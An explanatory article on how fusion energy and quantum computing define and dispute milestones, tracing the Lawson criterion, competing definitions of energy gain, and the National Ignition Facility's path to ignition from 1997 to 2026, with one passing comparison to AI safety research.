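# Contested milestones in fusion energy and quantum computing, and what they imply for AI safety research

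## How fusion and quantum computing measure progress

Fusion energy research aims to generate electricity by merging light atomic nuclei. Quantum computing aims to build machines that use quantum mechanics to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were developing fusion experiments by 1957, and physicists proposed quantum computers in the 1980s. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, and nobody has built a large quantum computer that corrects its own errors. Because these goals are so distant, researchers in both fields name milestones in advance, which are results they say will show progress. Examples include "breakeven" and "ignition" in fusion, and "quantum supremacy" and the "logical qubit" in quantum computing. Experts have argued, sometimes for years, over whether teams that claimed to have reached these milestones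 had done so. AI safety research faces a similar difficulty, since its end goal is also distant and has no agreed test.

People use headline milestones to allocate funding, decide whether to build the next machine, and tell the public how the work is going. American quantum policy in 2026 openly ties funding to a milestone. In June the Department of Energy announced a competition to demonstrate, by 2028, fault-tolerant quantum computers with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds". Such computers work reliably even though their parts make errors. The charge to SCAC (2026), the advisory committee of the department's Office of Science, calls for a roadmap to a 2028 machine and for "milestone-based investments". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that an executive order also requires the Energy Secretary to publish the planned computer's technical specifications.

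The US National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) explains why judgments of success matter so much to a young field. Success attracts funding and talent, which make further success more likely. A long stretch without success can drain both and give the field a bad reputation that holds it back for a long time. The report adds that people disagree about what success is. Some scientists are satisfied with an advance in quantum theory or experiment, while companies and venture investors also want a financial return.

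Decisions about the next machine depend on similar numbers. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) lists the stated missions of two future fusion devices as an energy gain of 2 for SPARC, a project of the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and 10 for ITER, an international project in France. Such decisions also have other motives. When the US nuclear weapons agency approved a project to raise the laser energy of the National Ignition Facility in California, its stated purpose was to assess and modernise the weapons stockpile (NNSA, 2026).

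Milestones usually reach the public as a single sentence. The German technology news site Heise reported in *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion* that researchers at the facility had in late 2022 generated more energy with a fusion reaction than they put into it. Whether they did depends on what counts as energy put in. Programmes tend to rely on a single number for different purposes, though a number that gives a physicist exactly what she needs may be of little use to an investor. A 2026 commentary in FedScoop, a news site on government technology, called for measures of progress that go beyond the largest qubit count in a press release.

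### Fusion fuel and how to hold it

Deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, are the least demanding of the candidate fusion fuels. When their nuclei merge, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron:

deuterium + tritium → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

One MeV (million electronvolts) is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, has an electric charge, so it can stay in the fuel and help keep it hot. The neutron has no charge and escapes with four-fifths of the energy. A power plant would catch the neutron in a surrounding blanket and turn the heat into electricity.

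Nuclei repel one another and merge only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.

No solid wall can hold matter like this. Magnetic confinement uses strong magnetic fields to keep the plasma in place, slow heat loss, and trap the alpha particles. The best-developed device for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel.

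In laser fusion, the main form of inertial confinement, only the fuel's own inertia holds it together, so all the fusion has to happen in the instant before the fuel flies apart. Laser beams heat the surface of a small hollow fuel capsule, either directly or by striking the inside of a surrounding metal enclosure, which then emits X-rays. The surface blows outward and drives the rest of the shell inward. The collapsing shell squeezes and heats a "hot spot" at the centre, where fusion starts before spreading into the colder, denser fuel around it.

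### The Lawson criterion

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet to be a useful energy source. The Lawson criterion compares the heat a plasma gains with the heat it loses. Alpha particles heat the plasma, which loses heat mainly through conduction and through the radiation electrons emit as nuclei deflect them.

Lawson first considered a plasma that loses energy only through radiation. Alpha heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so which one is larger depends only on temperature. For deuterium and tritium, alpha heating overtakes radiation at about 4.3 keV, or roughly 50 million degrees. Below that temperature, this idealised plasma cannot sustain itself at any density.

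Adding conduction, which Lawson left out and later versions of his analysis include, brings in the confinement time. The energy confinement time τ is the time in which the plasma would leak an amount of heat equal to its whole heat content. With n for density and T for temperature, a cubic metre of plasma holds heat 3nT, and therefore leaks 3nT/τ each second. Self-heating covers all the losses when

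¼n²R(T)E ≥ Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

where R(T) is the reactivity (how readily nuclei fuse at temperature T), E is the 3.5 MeV of the alpha particle, and C is a constant for the strength of the radiation. Rearranging gives

nτ ≥ 3T / (¼R(T)E − C√T)

Physicists now usually call this condition the Lawson criterion, and a plasma that meets it has reached ignition in the physical sense: it needs no outside heating. Density determines how often nuclei collide, temperature determines how likely a collision is to cause fusion, and confinement time measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that the required product of density and confinement time, nτ, is lowest at about 26 keV, where ignition requires 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. Producing as much fusion power as the fuel absorbs in heating requires about a sixth of that. In practice, designers of magnetic devices aim for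 10 to 20 keV, because the magnets have to hold less pressure at those temperatures.

Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa, so two very different methods can pursue the same goal. According to the data tables in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), ITER's projected plasma has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, while a 1994 implosion at the Nova laser lasted 50 trillionths of a second at a density more than ten billion times higher. The products of density and time are nearly equal. Nova was still far from ignition because its fuel reached a temperature of only 0.9 keV, compared with the 20 keV that ITER's designers expect.

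Higher density or longer confinement cannot make up for a low temperature, which weakens the field's most popular summary number, the "triple product" nTτ. It puts every experiment on one scale, but experiments with the same triple product can have quite different energy gains. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that compresses a magnetised fuel, achieved a triple product that reaches the breakeven line on Wurzel and Hsu's chart, but that line assumes a plasma at roughly 20 keV, and MagLIF's was at 2.6 keV. In laser fusion, the triple product even falls as results improve beyond ignition, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner. For that reason, Wurzel and Hsu stopped plotting it for the National Ignition Facility and plot energy gain instead.

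### Energy gain and the system boundary

Energy gain is the ratio of energy out to energy in, and its value depends on the system boundary, which determines which inputs and outputs count. Fusion researchers use several such ratios, connected by three efficiencies: *a*, the share of the delivered heating that the fuel absorbs; *h*, the share of the input electricity that arrives as delivered heating; and *e*, the share of the plant's total output that becomes electricity. The last two columns of the table show the other gains for a hypothetical experiment with a scientific gain of exactly 1, calculated from the typical efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu list. These are *a* = 0.9, *h* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.4 for magnetic fusion, and *a* = 0.009, *h* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.4 for laser fusion with an X-ray enclosure.

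| Gain | Formula | Boundary | Magnetic | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | fusion energy ÷ heating absorbed by the fuel | the fuel itself | 1.1 | about 110 |
| Scientific gain | fusion energy ÷ heating delivered to the plasma or target = *a* × fuel gain | the vacuum vessel | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-plug gain | fusion energy ÷ electricity drawn to run the plasma or implosion = *h* × scientific gain | the electrical socket, with output still counted as heat | 0.7 | 0.1 |
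| Engineering gain | electricity sent to the grid ÷ electricity fed back to run the plant = *e* × *h* × (scientific gain + 1) − 1 | the whole power plant | −0.44 | −0.92 |

A scientific gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. The last formula includes the "+ 1" because the heating energy also leaves the plasma as heat, which the plant can convert to electricity along with the fusion energy. A plant with a negative engineering gain has to buy power. The imaginary laser plant would need to do so, since it would recover only 8 per cent of the electricity it used.

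Real results show the same spread. Experiments in 2021 at the OMEGA laser in Rochester, New York, released more fusion energy than the hot spot contained, a form of fuel gain above 1. Wurzel and Hsu report a scientific gain of 0.02 for the same experiments. Fuel gain describes the burning fuel, while scientific gain also reflects how well the heating reaches it, so Wurzel and Hsu prefer scientific gain for judging how much physics risk remains. It leaves out the inefficiency of the lasers or heaters and of the turbines, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether a power plant would work.

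The laser column also shows why breakeven and ignition are so close together in laser fusion. Only about 0.6 per cent of the laser's energy ends up in the hot spot, so a laser experiment can hardly reach breakeven unless the fuel ignites and multiplies that energy. A magnetic device can pass breakeven with its heaters still running, and might even serve as a commercial plant without igniting.

Lawson calculated that a "useful" reactor would need a gain above 2. He assumed that a third of the output could return as useful energy. At a gain of 2, the total output (fusion energy plus the input) is three times the input, so a third of it only replaces the input and leaves no electricity to sell. Wurzel and Hsu use a rule of thumb that wall-plug gain should be at least 10, which leaves roughly three units of electricity for the grid for each unit fed back. Magnetic fusion then needs a scientific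 gain of about 20 or more, if its heating systems are at least 50 per cent efficient. Laser fusion, whose lasers are about 10 per cent efficient, needs 100 or more. The National Ignition Facility's record shot of April 2025 had a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

These thresholds depend on a plant's engineering. A plant that could turn 95 per cent of its output into electricity and 90 per cent of its input electricity into heating would deliver net power at a scientific gain of only 0.5. A steam turbine converts only about 40 per cent, but the calculation suggests that scientific breakeven is not a physical requirement for every fusion plant. Wurzel and Hsu would reserve the term fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1.

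They also warn against reading too much into gain of any kind. They think fusion has to advance along three equally important axes: energy gain, economics and social acceptance. A device with an excellent gain may be too complex to maintain, too expensive to build, or unwelcome to regulators and neighbours. When they wrote in 2021, most private fusion companies had chosen designs with lower demonstrated performance than tokamaks or laser implosions because they expected those designs to be easier to make affordable and acceptable. Ranking the companies by gain alone would ignore these expected advantages.

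### Qubits, gates and noise

The early case for quantum computers was that they might simulate molecules and materials better than ordinary computers, which model them poorly. Molecules and materials behave according to quantum mechanics, and so would the computer. Interest grew in the 1990s with Shor's algorithm, which the National Academies note could threaten some of the cryptography in use if someone ran it on a quantum computer.

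An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. Its quantum counterpart, the qubit, is a physical system with two usable energy levels, such as a superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. Users therefore run the same program many times and collect statistics.

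A gate is a basic operation, usually on one or two qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. In hardware, a gate is typically an electromagnetic pulse whose shape, frequency, strength and duration engineers have tuned to change the qubits' state as intended. Some two-qubit gates can entangle qubits, which means that describing each qubit separately doesn't fully describe the pair. For example, they can leave the pair in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, in which each qubit is equally likely to give 0 or 1 when measured, but the two results always match.

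A complete description of n qubits needs 2ⁿ complex numbers, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. A classical computer that simulates the qubits directly has to store the whole list, which doubles with each added qubit. At 16 bytes per number, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good desktop computer. Forty qubits take about 18 terabytes, and fifty take about 18 petabytes. Because other methods avoid storing the full list for some circuits, a quantum computer has to beat the classical baseline, which is the best known non-quantum method and machine for the same task at a given date. Lall, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* that this baseline rises as classical hardware and algorithms improve.

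The main obstacle for quantum computers is noise. Stray interactions with the surroundings disturb the qubits, and the control pulses are never quite exact. Both cause errors that can spoil the output, and the errors build up as a computation gets longer.

Fidelity is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close the state a device prepared is to the intended state. If the intended state is |ψ⟩ and the matrix ρ describes the actual, noisy one, a common definition is F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩, the probability that a test for the intended state would succeed. Small errors compound as circuits get longer. As a rough guide, if each gate works with probability 0.995 and failures are independent, a circuit of 100 gates runs without error about 61 per cent of the time, and a circuit of 1,000 gates less than 1 per cent of the time.

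Measuring fidelity is straightforward for a few qubits. Experimenters prepare the same state repeatedly, measure it in different ways, and reconstruct it in full. But the work grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Comparing a large circuit's output with the ideal output also requires calculating the ideal output on a classical computer, which becomes impractical at the point where a quantum computer would start to be useful. Researchers then use indirect estimates, such as the cross-entropy benchmark that Google used in 2019.

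Few researchers expect to eliminate noise, so the usual plan is to correct the errors it causes. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum information encoded across several physical qubits (the individual hardware elements) so that the machine can detect or correct errors among them.

### Counting qubits

The number of physical qubits is the simplest measure of a quantum computer, but a poor one on its own. The National Academies observed that by mid-2018 several companies had announced chips with more than 50 qubits without publishing gate error rates for them. The largest superconducting machine with a reported rate had 20 qubits, and its two-qubit gates failed about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a run of 20 such gates has roughly a one in three chance of finishing without an error.

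The committee thought it too early to predict when a large error-corrected machine would arrive, and proposed tracking progress toward one instead. For machines without error correction, it suggested recording how long the field takes to double the number of qubits while keeping the average error rate fixed, so that adding worse qubits would not count as progress. Once error correction works, it suggested counting logical qubits. This count is the number of physical qubits in the machine divided by the number needed to make one logical qubit of a set quality, such as one that fails less than once in 10¹² operations. The committee expected early machines to score below one.

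A count of logical qubits is only as reliable as its assumption about their quality. Lall and colleagues caution that a standard set of benchmarks could influence funding and the market success of a given type of hardware. One family of tests they review runs circuits of increasing width and length and grades each as pass or fail. They describe the choice of pass mark as largely arbitrary and warn that it may favour one kind of machine over another.

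## Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a stadium-sized laser whose 192 beams converge on a target smaller than a dime. The US government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding any. The date when NIF first achieved ignition, the milestone it is named after, is debatable. The laboratory's scientists hold that it was August 2021, but by the definition the programme had used since 1997, it was December 2022, after 13 years of operation.

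### The Nova Technical Contract

Livermore's previous laser, Nova, had ten beams and could deliver about 40 kilojoules (kJ) of ultraviolet light. NIF's designers wanted 1.8 megajoules (MJ), 45 times as much. Nova was far too weak to ignite a capsule, so the programme needed another way to judge whether a larger laser would succeed. In 1990 it adopted the Nova Technical Contract, a list of twelve experimental objectives to complete before building an ignition machine. Seven concerned the hohlraum, the small metal enclosure that turns laser light into X-rays, and five concerned the implosion of the fuel capsule inside it.

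Nova's limited power restricted what researchers could test, so the contract's requirements were often less demanding than NIF's. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), published the year NIF's construction began, compares the two sets of requirements. The table shows four of the quantities compared. Convergence is the capsule's starting radius divided by its radius at greatest compression.

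| Quantity | Needed at NIF | Set for Nova | Nova, June 1994 | Nova, November 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light scattered back out | under 20% | under 20% | under 10% | 10–30%, less with smoothed beams |
| X-ray temperature in the hohlraum | 300 eV | 210–270 eV | 220–270 eV | 190 eV |
| Bending of the beams | under 1° | under 1° | under 1° | 12° |
| Convergence in a NIF-like target | 25–35 | up to 20 | 10 | 10 |

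By the time the Department of Energy approved the project in 1994, an advisory subcommittee had accepted eight of the twelve objectives as met. Most of the hohlraum results came from empty gold hohlraums and bags of gas that stood in for the plasma inside a NIF target. The NIF design then had a lining to slow the expansion of the hohlraum's walls. Simulations and experiments showed that plasma from the lining would collect along the axis and ruin the symmetry of the implosion, so the designers switched to a hohlraum filled with gas. Tests of the new design were more realistic and gave worse results. The hohlraum was cooler, more light bounced back out, and the beams bent. By the end of 1996, Nova no longer met several of the objectives it had met in 1994.

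It had never met the convergence objective. The committee called the objective "unrealistic" because no existing laser could reach the required value. The original figure of 20 came from two-dimensional calculations, which left out the uneven lighting in a hohlraum with only ten beams. Newer three-dimensional calculations gave a convergence of 10 for Nova, matching the experiments, and 35 for NIF. Capsules in a differently shaped hohlraum had also reached 24 on Nova, which suggested that uneven lighting had caused the lower convergence.

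The committee still advised going ahead. It judged that what physicists had learned mattered more than the numbers they had missed. The physicists believed they understood the new losses and had a remedy. When they "smoothed" a single Nova beam to remove its bright spots, it scattered back only 9 per cent of its light at the intensity NIF needed, and they planned to test all ten beams this way within the year. The programme had met several surprises since 1990, and none had forced more than a modest change to the laser. NIF also had some margin, since calculations suggested that certain targets would ignite at around 1 MJ.

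The last part of the case was that NIF would attract and train weapons scientists and supply them with data whether or not a capsule ignited, as the committee wrote in its summary for the National Academies. The committee judged ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". Completing the convergence objective would add some confidence, but not enough to justify a delay.

That forecast came true, though it took 25 years. The committee's treatment of convergence was weaker. It used computer models to explain the missed objective, even though the objective was partly a test of whether those models could be trusted. It acknowledged that no code of the time could simulate a whole imploding capsule in three dimensions from first principles. NIF's first targets needed a convergence of 30 to 35, and they failed partly because instabilities did more damage than the models had predicted, so the contract's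 convergence objective had addressed the right problem.

### Choosing a definition

The Lawson criterion defines ignition in physical terms, but the 1997 committee found that laser fusion researchers did not agree on what the word meant in practice. It therefore adopted an "operative definition" for its report, "gain greater than unity", where gain meant scientific gain, known in laser fusion as target gain.

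The National Research Council committee based this choice on a graph from Livermore, which plotted the predicted fusion energy of NIF's main target design against laser energy. The capsule would yield almost nothing up to a certain laser energy, and then the yield would rise to its full value over a small further range. At NIF's planned 1.8 MJ, the predicted gain was about 6, or some 11 MJ of fusion energy. The rise is so steep because alpha particles heat the fuel, hotter fuel fuses faster, and faster fusion makes more alpha particles. The committee noted that plotting yield against the smoothness of the capsule or the uniformity of the laser would give much the same curve.

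If energy yield rises steeply enough at ignition, the exact gain chosen as the threshold hardly matters, because capsules that ignite in the physical sense should reach a gain well above 1 and the rest should stay far below it. A gain of 1 was also a convenient threshold because anyone can check it by dividing one measured energy by another.

The committee named two earlier points on the curve that instruments could detect. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha particles deposit enough energy to double the temperature at the centre. At about 0.3, fusion spreads from the centre into the colder, denser fuel around it. Many physicists would call that second event ignition, but the committee reserved the word for a gain above 1. Under its definition, fuel could burn outward at a gain between 0.3 and 1 without counting as ignited. The predicted curve made a gain in that range unlikely, but the August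 2021 shot produced one.

### The 2012 deadline

NIF's 1997 budget was $1.15 billion, and its builders expected to finish in September 2003. They finished in March 2009, at a cost of $3.5 billion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons agency that funds NIF, had set up a separate project in 2005, the National Ignition Campaign, to achieve ignition. The campaign kept almost exactly the 1997 standard, a fusion output at least equal to the laser energy.

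*Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, criticised how NNSA had managed the campaign. The campaign's cost had risen from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, and its end date had slipped by a year, to 30 September 2012. Its goal had also grown, and scientists now had to achieve ignition repeatedly and reliably by that date and have a working platform ready for weapons experiments. Agency rules required the head of NNSA to approve such changes in writing, but the participants had revised the plan three times without that approval.

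The auditors also examined how the science was being reviewed. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, had warned in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was unlikely and had recommended a standing committee of outside experts. Livermore took four years to create one. The laboratory chose the members, had them report to its director, and planned to consult them on results only after finishing a series of experiments. GAO doubted that such a committee could give frank advice, and NNSA agreed to act on GAO's recommendations.

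The campaign's scientists were more optimistic. They planned to first attempt ignition with only 1.2 to 1.3 MJ, well short of the laser's full energy, because they expected improved targets to need less. The best shots of 2011 and 2012 yielded about 2.5 kJ, several hundred times less than the laser energy. According to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012), the laser was by then firing at 2 MJ, more than it was designed for. The problem was in the target, where too little of the energy reached the capsule, and the capsule's shell either moved too slowly or mixed with the fuel.

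Edward Moses, who ran NIF, described the same results as only "a factor of two in pressure" away from where alpha heating should begin. Because yield rises steeply with pressure, a shot can be within a factor of two in pressure and still hundreds of times too low in yield. Outsiders judging how close the campaign had come could use either number.

A review panel under Alvin Trivelpiece, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued against cutting the programme for missing its deadline. The panel thought it "often unrealistic" to demand a particular result from discovery science by a set date and at a set cost. It pointed to the work already put into NIF, the value of the extreme states of matter it could create, and the quality of the results so far. Moses agreed that scientific results do not normally come on a schedule.

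The panel had a point, since nobody can schedule a discovery. But the programme had told its funders what the machine would do, and in 2009 its supporters had come close to promising ignition. The missed date exposed their overconfidence in the simulations, which a vaguer goal might have hidden for years. NNSA let the campaign end on time and gave other experiments a larger share of laser time.

Three and a half years later, NNSA's reviewers confirmed that the simulations were at fault, as Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) reported. They attributed the campaign's failure to codes that left out necessary physics, a failure to appreciate this, and poor management of the programme as a scientific effort. They wrote that the question was now whether NIF could ignite in its current form, "not when it will occur", and they knew of no target design that would guarantee ignition.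 NNSA's new goal was to determine by 2020 whether ignition on NIF was possible at all.

Stephen Dean, who heads the non-profit group Fusion Power Associates, thought officials were protecting themselves. "They don't want to be held to ignition," he told Physics Today. Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion research at the US Naval Research Laboratory, felt vindicated. In 1995 he had predicted that plasma instabilities and unpredictable magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition requires. Instability and lopsided implosions did prove to be the main obstacles and held NIF back for a decade, but NIF eventually achieved ignition.

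### Fuel gain above 1

After 2012 the Livermore team gave up some compression in exchange for stability. In their "high-foot" design, they raised the laser power early in the pulse, which sent a stronger first shock through the capsule. This made the fuel harder to compress, but ripples on the capsule grew less, and the yield eventually rose tenfold, to about 25 kJ. Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues (2014) reported that fusion had released more energy than the implosion had deposited in the fuel, a fuel gain above 1. They stated plainly that ignition was still to come.

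Most of the energy NIF uses is lost before it reaches the fuel. Omar Hurricane, the chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, set out the losses in a talk, *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* (2023). NIF's capacitors store 300 to 400 MJ. Between 1 and 1.9 MJ of that reaches the target as laser light, 150 to 250 kJ reaches the capsule as X-rays, and 10 to 20 kJ ends up in the fuel. A shot with a fuel gain of 1 therefore has a target gain of roughly 0.01, which is below the first marker on the 1997 committee's scale.

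The result had been in the news since October 2013. The Verge Today's *National fusion project passes new milestone* (2013) described a fuel that "emitted more energy than it absorbed", and added that the process as a whole still lost energy. Both statements were correct, but only if "absorbed" is read as excluding about 99 per cent of the laser light. Nine years later, when NIF reached a target gain above 1, Thomas's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022) described an experiment that released more energy "than was applied to it". A casual reader could easily mistake the two reports for the same news, although the later shot produced more than a hundred times as much energy.

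### The shot of August 2021

Over several rounds of redesign, the team replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, cut the amount of gas in the hohlraum, and learned to control the symmetry of the implosion by shifting energy between beams. It then made the capsules larger without losing much pressure. By early 2021 it had produced a "burning plasma", in which alpha particles supply more heat than the implosion does. The best of these shots yielded 170 kJ, a target gain of 0.09.

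For the next attempt, the team narrowed the holes through which the laser enters the hohlraum, so that fewer X-rays leaked out. They used the saved energy to keep the laser at high power for longer. The capsule therefore coasted for less time between the end of the pulse and full compression, and lost less pressure. They also used a capsule with far fewer defects and a thinner filling tube. On 8 August 2021, the shot produced 1.37 MJ of fusion energy from 1.92 MJ of laser light, eight times the previous best yield and more than twice what the team had expected. The target gain, which is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy, was 0.72. Relative to the energy the capsule absorbed, the gain was 5.8.

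At first the laboratory was cautious about what to call this shot. In World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*, the facility described itself as "at the threshold of fusion ignition". A year later, in an article by Padilla (2022), the laboratory called the same shot "scientific ignition". The change followed an analysis in *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues, 2022), which tested the shot against nine versions of the Lawson criterion and found that it met them all.

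In laser fusion the criterion has to allow for a loss that Lawson's steady plasma did not have. Besides losing heat through radiation and conduction, the hot spot cools when it pushes the surrounding fuel outward. For each gram of plasma, the balance is

c × dT/dt = alpha heating − radiation − conduction − (p/m) × dV/dt

where c is the heat capacity, T the temperature, p the pressure, m the mass and V the volume. While the capsule is collapsing, V shrinks and the last term adds heat. Once it rebounds, the same term removes heat. The fuel ignites if alpha heating stays larger than all the losses for long enough to make the temperature run away, which takes some tens of trillionths of a second.

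No instrument can measure these terms directly. Physicists infer them from the neutrons and X-rays that escape, and various groups have proposed different shortcuts for doing so. One of the simpler ones compares the energy of the alpha particles with the heat in the hot spot. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, and about half the fusion has taken place by the moment of peak burn, so the test is

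(yield ÷ 5) ÷ (2 × hot-spot energy) > 1.4

The August shot had a yield of 1,370 kJ and a hot-spot energy of about 55 kJ, which gives 2.5. The best burning-plasma shot had a yield of 170 kJ and a hot-spot energy of 17.4 kJ, which gives just under 1. Other versions of the criterion combine pressure with radius, pressure with duration, or density with temperature. For most versions, Abu-Shawareb and colleagues estimate a probability above 99 per cent that the August shot passed, and a probability at or near zero for earlier shots.

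The nine tests draw on the same few measurements, so they are not independent evidence, and the last depends on a simulation of the shot. Some leave out the energy lost to expansion, so they cannot distinguish an ignited plasma from one that is only burning, and the earlier shots also passed one of these. Scientists who devised most of the tests helped write the paper. Still, the results would be hard to explain without ignition. The changes to the target were modest, yet the fuel's temperature roughly doubled and the yield rose eightfold, as one would expect if the shot had entered the steep rise in yield that comes with ignition.

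### Which definition should count?

The August shot failed one test of ignition, the 1997 definition, but Hurricane argued that this was the wrong test to apply. He told Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, that ignition is a physical event and that NIF had shown it "without ambiguity". A target gain of 1 is an accounting threshold. It depends on how much laser light the hohlraum wastes, which has nothing to do with whether the fuel is heating itself. It does not mean net energy either, because less than 1 per cent of the electricity NIF uses reaches the target as light. Hurricane called breakeven "the next public relations event", although he wanted to reach it too.

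His colleagues added that people had sometimes treated ignition and target gain as the same thing for simplicity, because the methods for assessing the power balance of an implosion did not exist until the past decade. On this view, the 1997 committee used target gain as a stand-in for ignition, which it could not measure but physicists could by 2021.

There are good reasons to resist this change of definition. The committee wrote its definition before anyone knew the results, the campaign adopted nearly the same one, and the public paid for a machine that was supposed to meet it. The laboratory began to favour a different definition when it had a shot that met the new definition but not the old one. Target gain can be calculated from just two measured energies, whereas the Lawson tests require a model of the hot spot and considerable expertise, most of it inside the programme. Even if the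 new definition is better physics, a programme that is allowed to change its definition after seeing the data has a much easier test to pass.

The team also could not reproduce the August result. Hurricane and some of his colleagues wanted to repeat the shot, but managers allowed only a few attempts. Mark Herrmann, then a senior manager at Livermore, remembered three repeats and Hurricane remembered four. Their yields ranged from less than a fifth of the August figure to about half. The leading explanation was that tiny voids and pits in the diamond capsules let carbon into the hot spot, where it radiated heat away. Hurricane said the coating process, like baking bread, never comes out exactly the same.

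Hurricane told Cartlidge that the repeats had also met some versions of the Lawson criterion, and that the difference was "not as binary" as people made out. But if a shot can pass some of the tests and fail others, ignition is a less sharply defined event than his argument requires, and someone still has to decide how many passes are enough. The critics saw the scatter as further evidence that NIF was a poor test bed for fusion energy. They were surely right where power plants are concerned, since a plant would have to ignite capsules continually. But a single success is enough to show that something is possible, and an unstable process near its threshold is bound to give scattered results.

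The 2021 claim holds up well as a statement about physics, and later events strengthened it, but the programme had not reached the milestone it had announced.

### The shot of December 2022

*Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) describes how the team sought more reliable results by raising the laser energy by about 7 per cent, to 2.05 MJ, and making the capsule wall slightly thicker. The first attempt, in September 2022, did about as well as the August 2021 shot, even though its capsule had many more impurities and the implosion came out flattened. This was encouraging because it meant the new design could tolerate flaws. The team then adjusted how much energy passed between the beams, which made the implosion rounder.

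On 5 December 2022 the corrected design yielded 3.15 MJ, about two and a half times the September result. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) reports a yield of 3.1 MJ and a target gain of 1.5, and describes the result as the first laboratory demonstration of a target gain above 1. NIF had now met every definition of ignition. Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester had told Cartlidge in 2022 that a gain of 1 might take two to five years.

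The table works this one shot through each definition of gain. The figures for the fuel and the capsule are Kritcher's estimates.

| Gain | Energy counted as input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | 10–15 kJ delivered to the fuel | about 250 |
| Capsule gain | about 250 kJ of X-rays absorbed by the capsule | about 12 |
| Target gain | 2.05 MJ of laser light | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | 300–400 MJ of electricity for the laser | about 0.01 |
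| Engineering gain | 300 MJ of electricity, compared with what a plant could regenerate | −0.99 |

The last row is hypothetical, because NIF has no turbines. A plant that captured all the fusion energy and all the laser energy as heat would have 5.2 MJ. At a typical efficiency of 40 per cent, it could convert this to 2.1 MJ of electricity, and it would have to buy the other 298 MJ it needed. Hurricane uses "engineering gain" for what the table calls wall-plug gain. All the figures in the table describe the same event, which lasted less than a billionth of a second, but the highest is about 25,000 times the lowest positive figure.

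### Later records

NIF has beaten the December result several times. In October 2023 it fired 2.2 MJ at an ignition target for the first time and produced 3.4 MJ, according to the trade site Optics.org (*NIF achieves record laser energy*, 2023). A shot in February 2024 yielded 5.2 MJ, with a target gain of about 2.3. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) said it wanted the extra laser energy because performance is so sensitive to it that a little more makes the results less variable.

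NIF set its record yield on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser light produced 8.6 MJ. This was the second try at a target design that had given 5 MJ in February, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse. Two shots of the same design differed by more than 3 MJ, so the process remains sensitive to small flaws. By October 2025 NIF had achieved ignition ten times, according to the news site OKDIARIO. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reported that the laboratory was describing ignition as repeatable in March 2026. The record was still 8.6 MJ at that time, and no higher yield has been announced since.

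One reason may be damage to the laser. In February, NIF's director told users that debris from experiments had been damaging the final optics and that delays in maintenance funding had made the problem worse (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). Livermore had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ, roughly the energy of the August 2021 shot. It was refurbishing the 32 worst-affected of the 192 beamlines so that the laser could return to 2.05 MJ later in the year, and would consider returning to 2.2 MJ in the 2027 fiscal year. The upgrade that NNSA approved in April 2026 should raise the energy to 2.6 MJ. Brunton expected it to begin operating in 2032, given enough funding, and to raise yields above 30 MJ.

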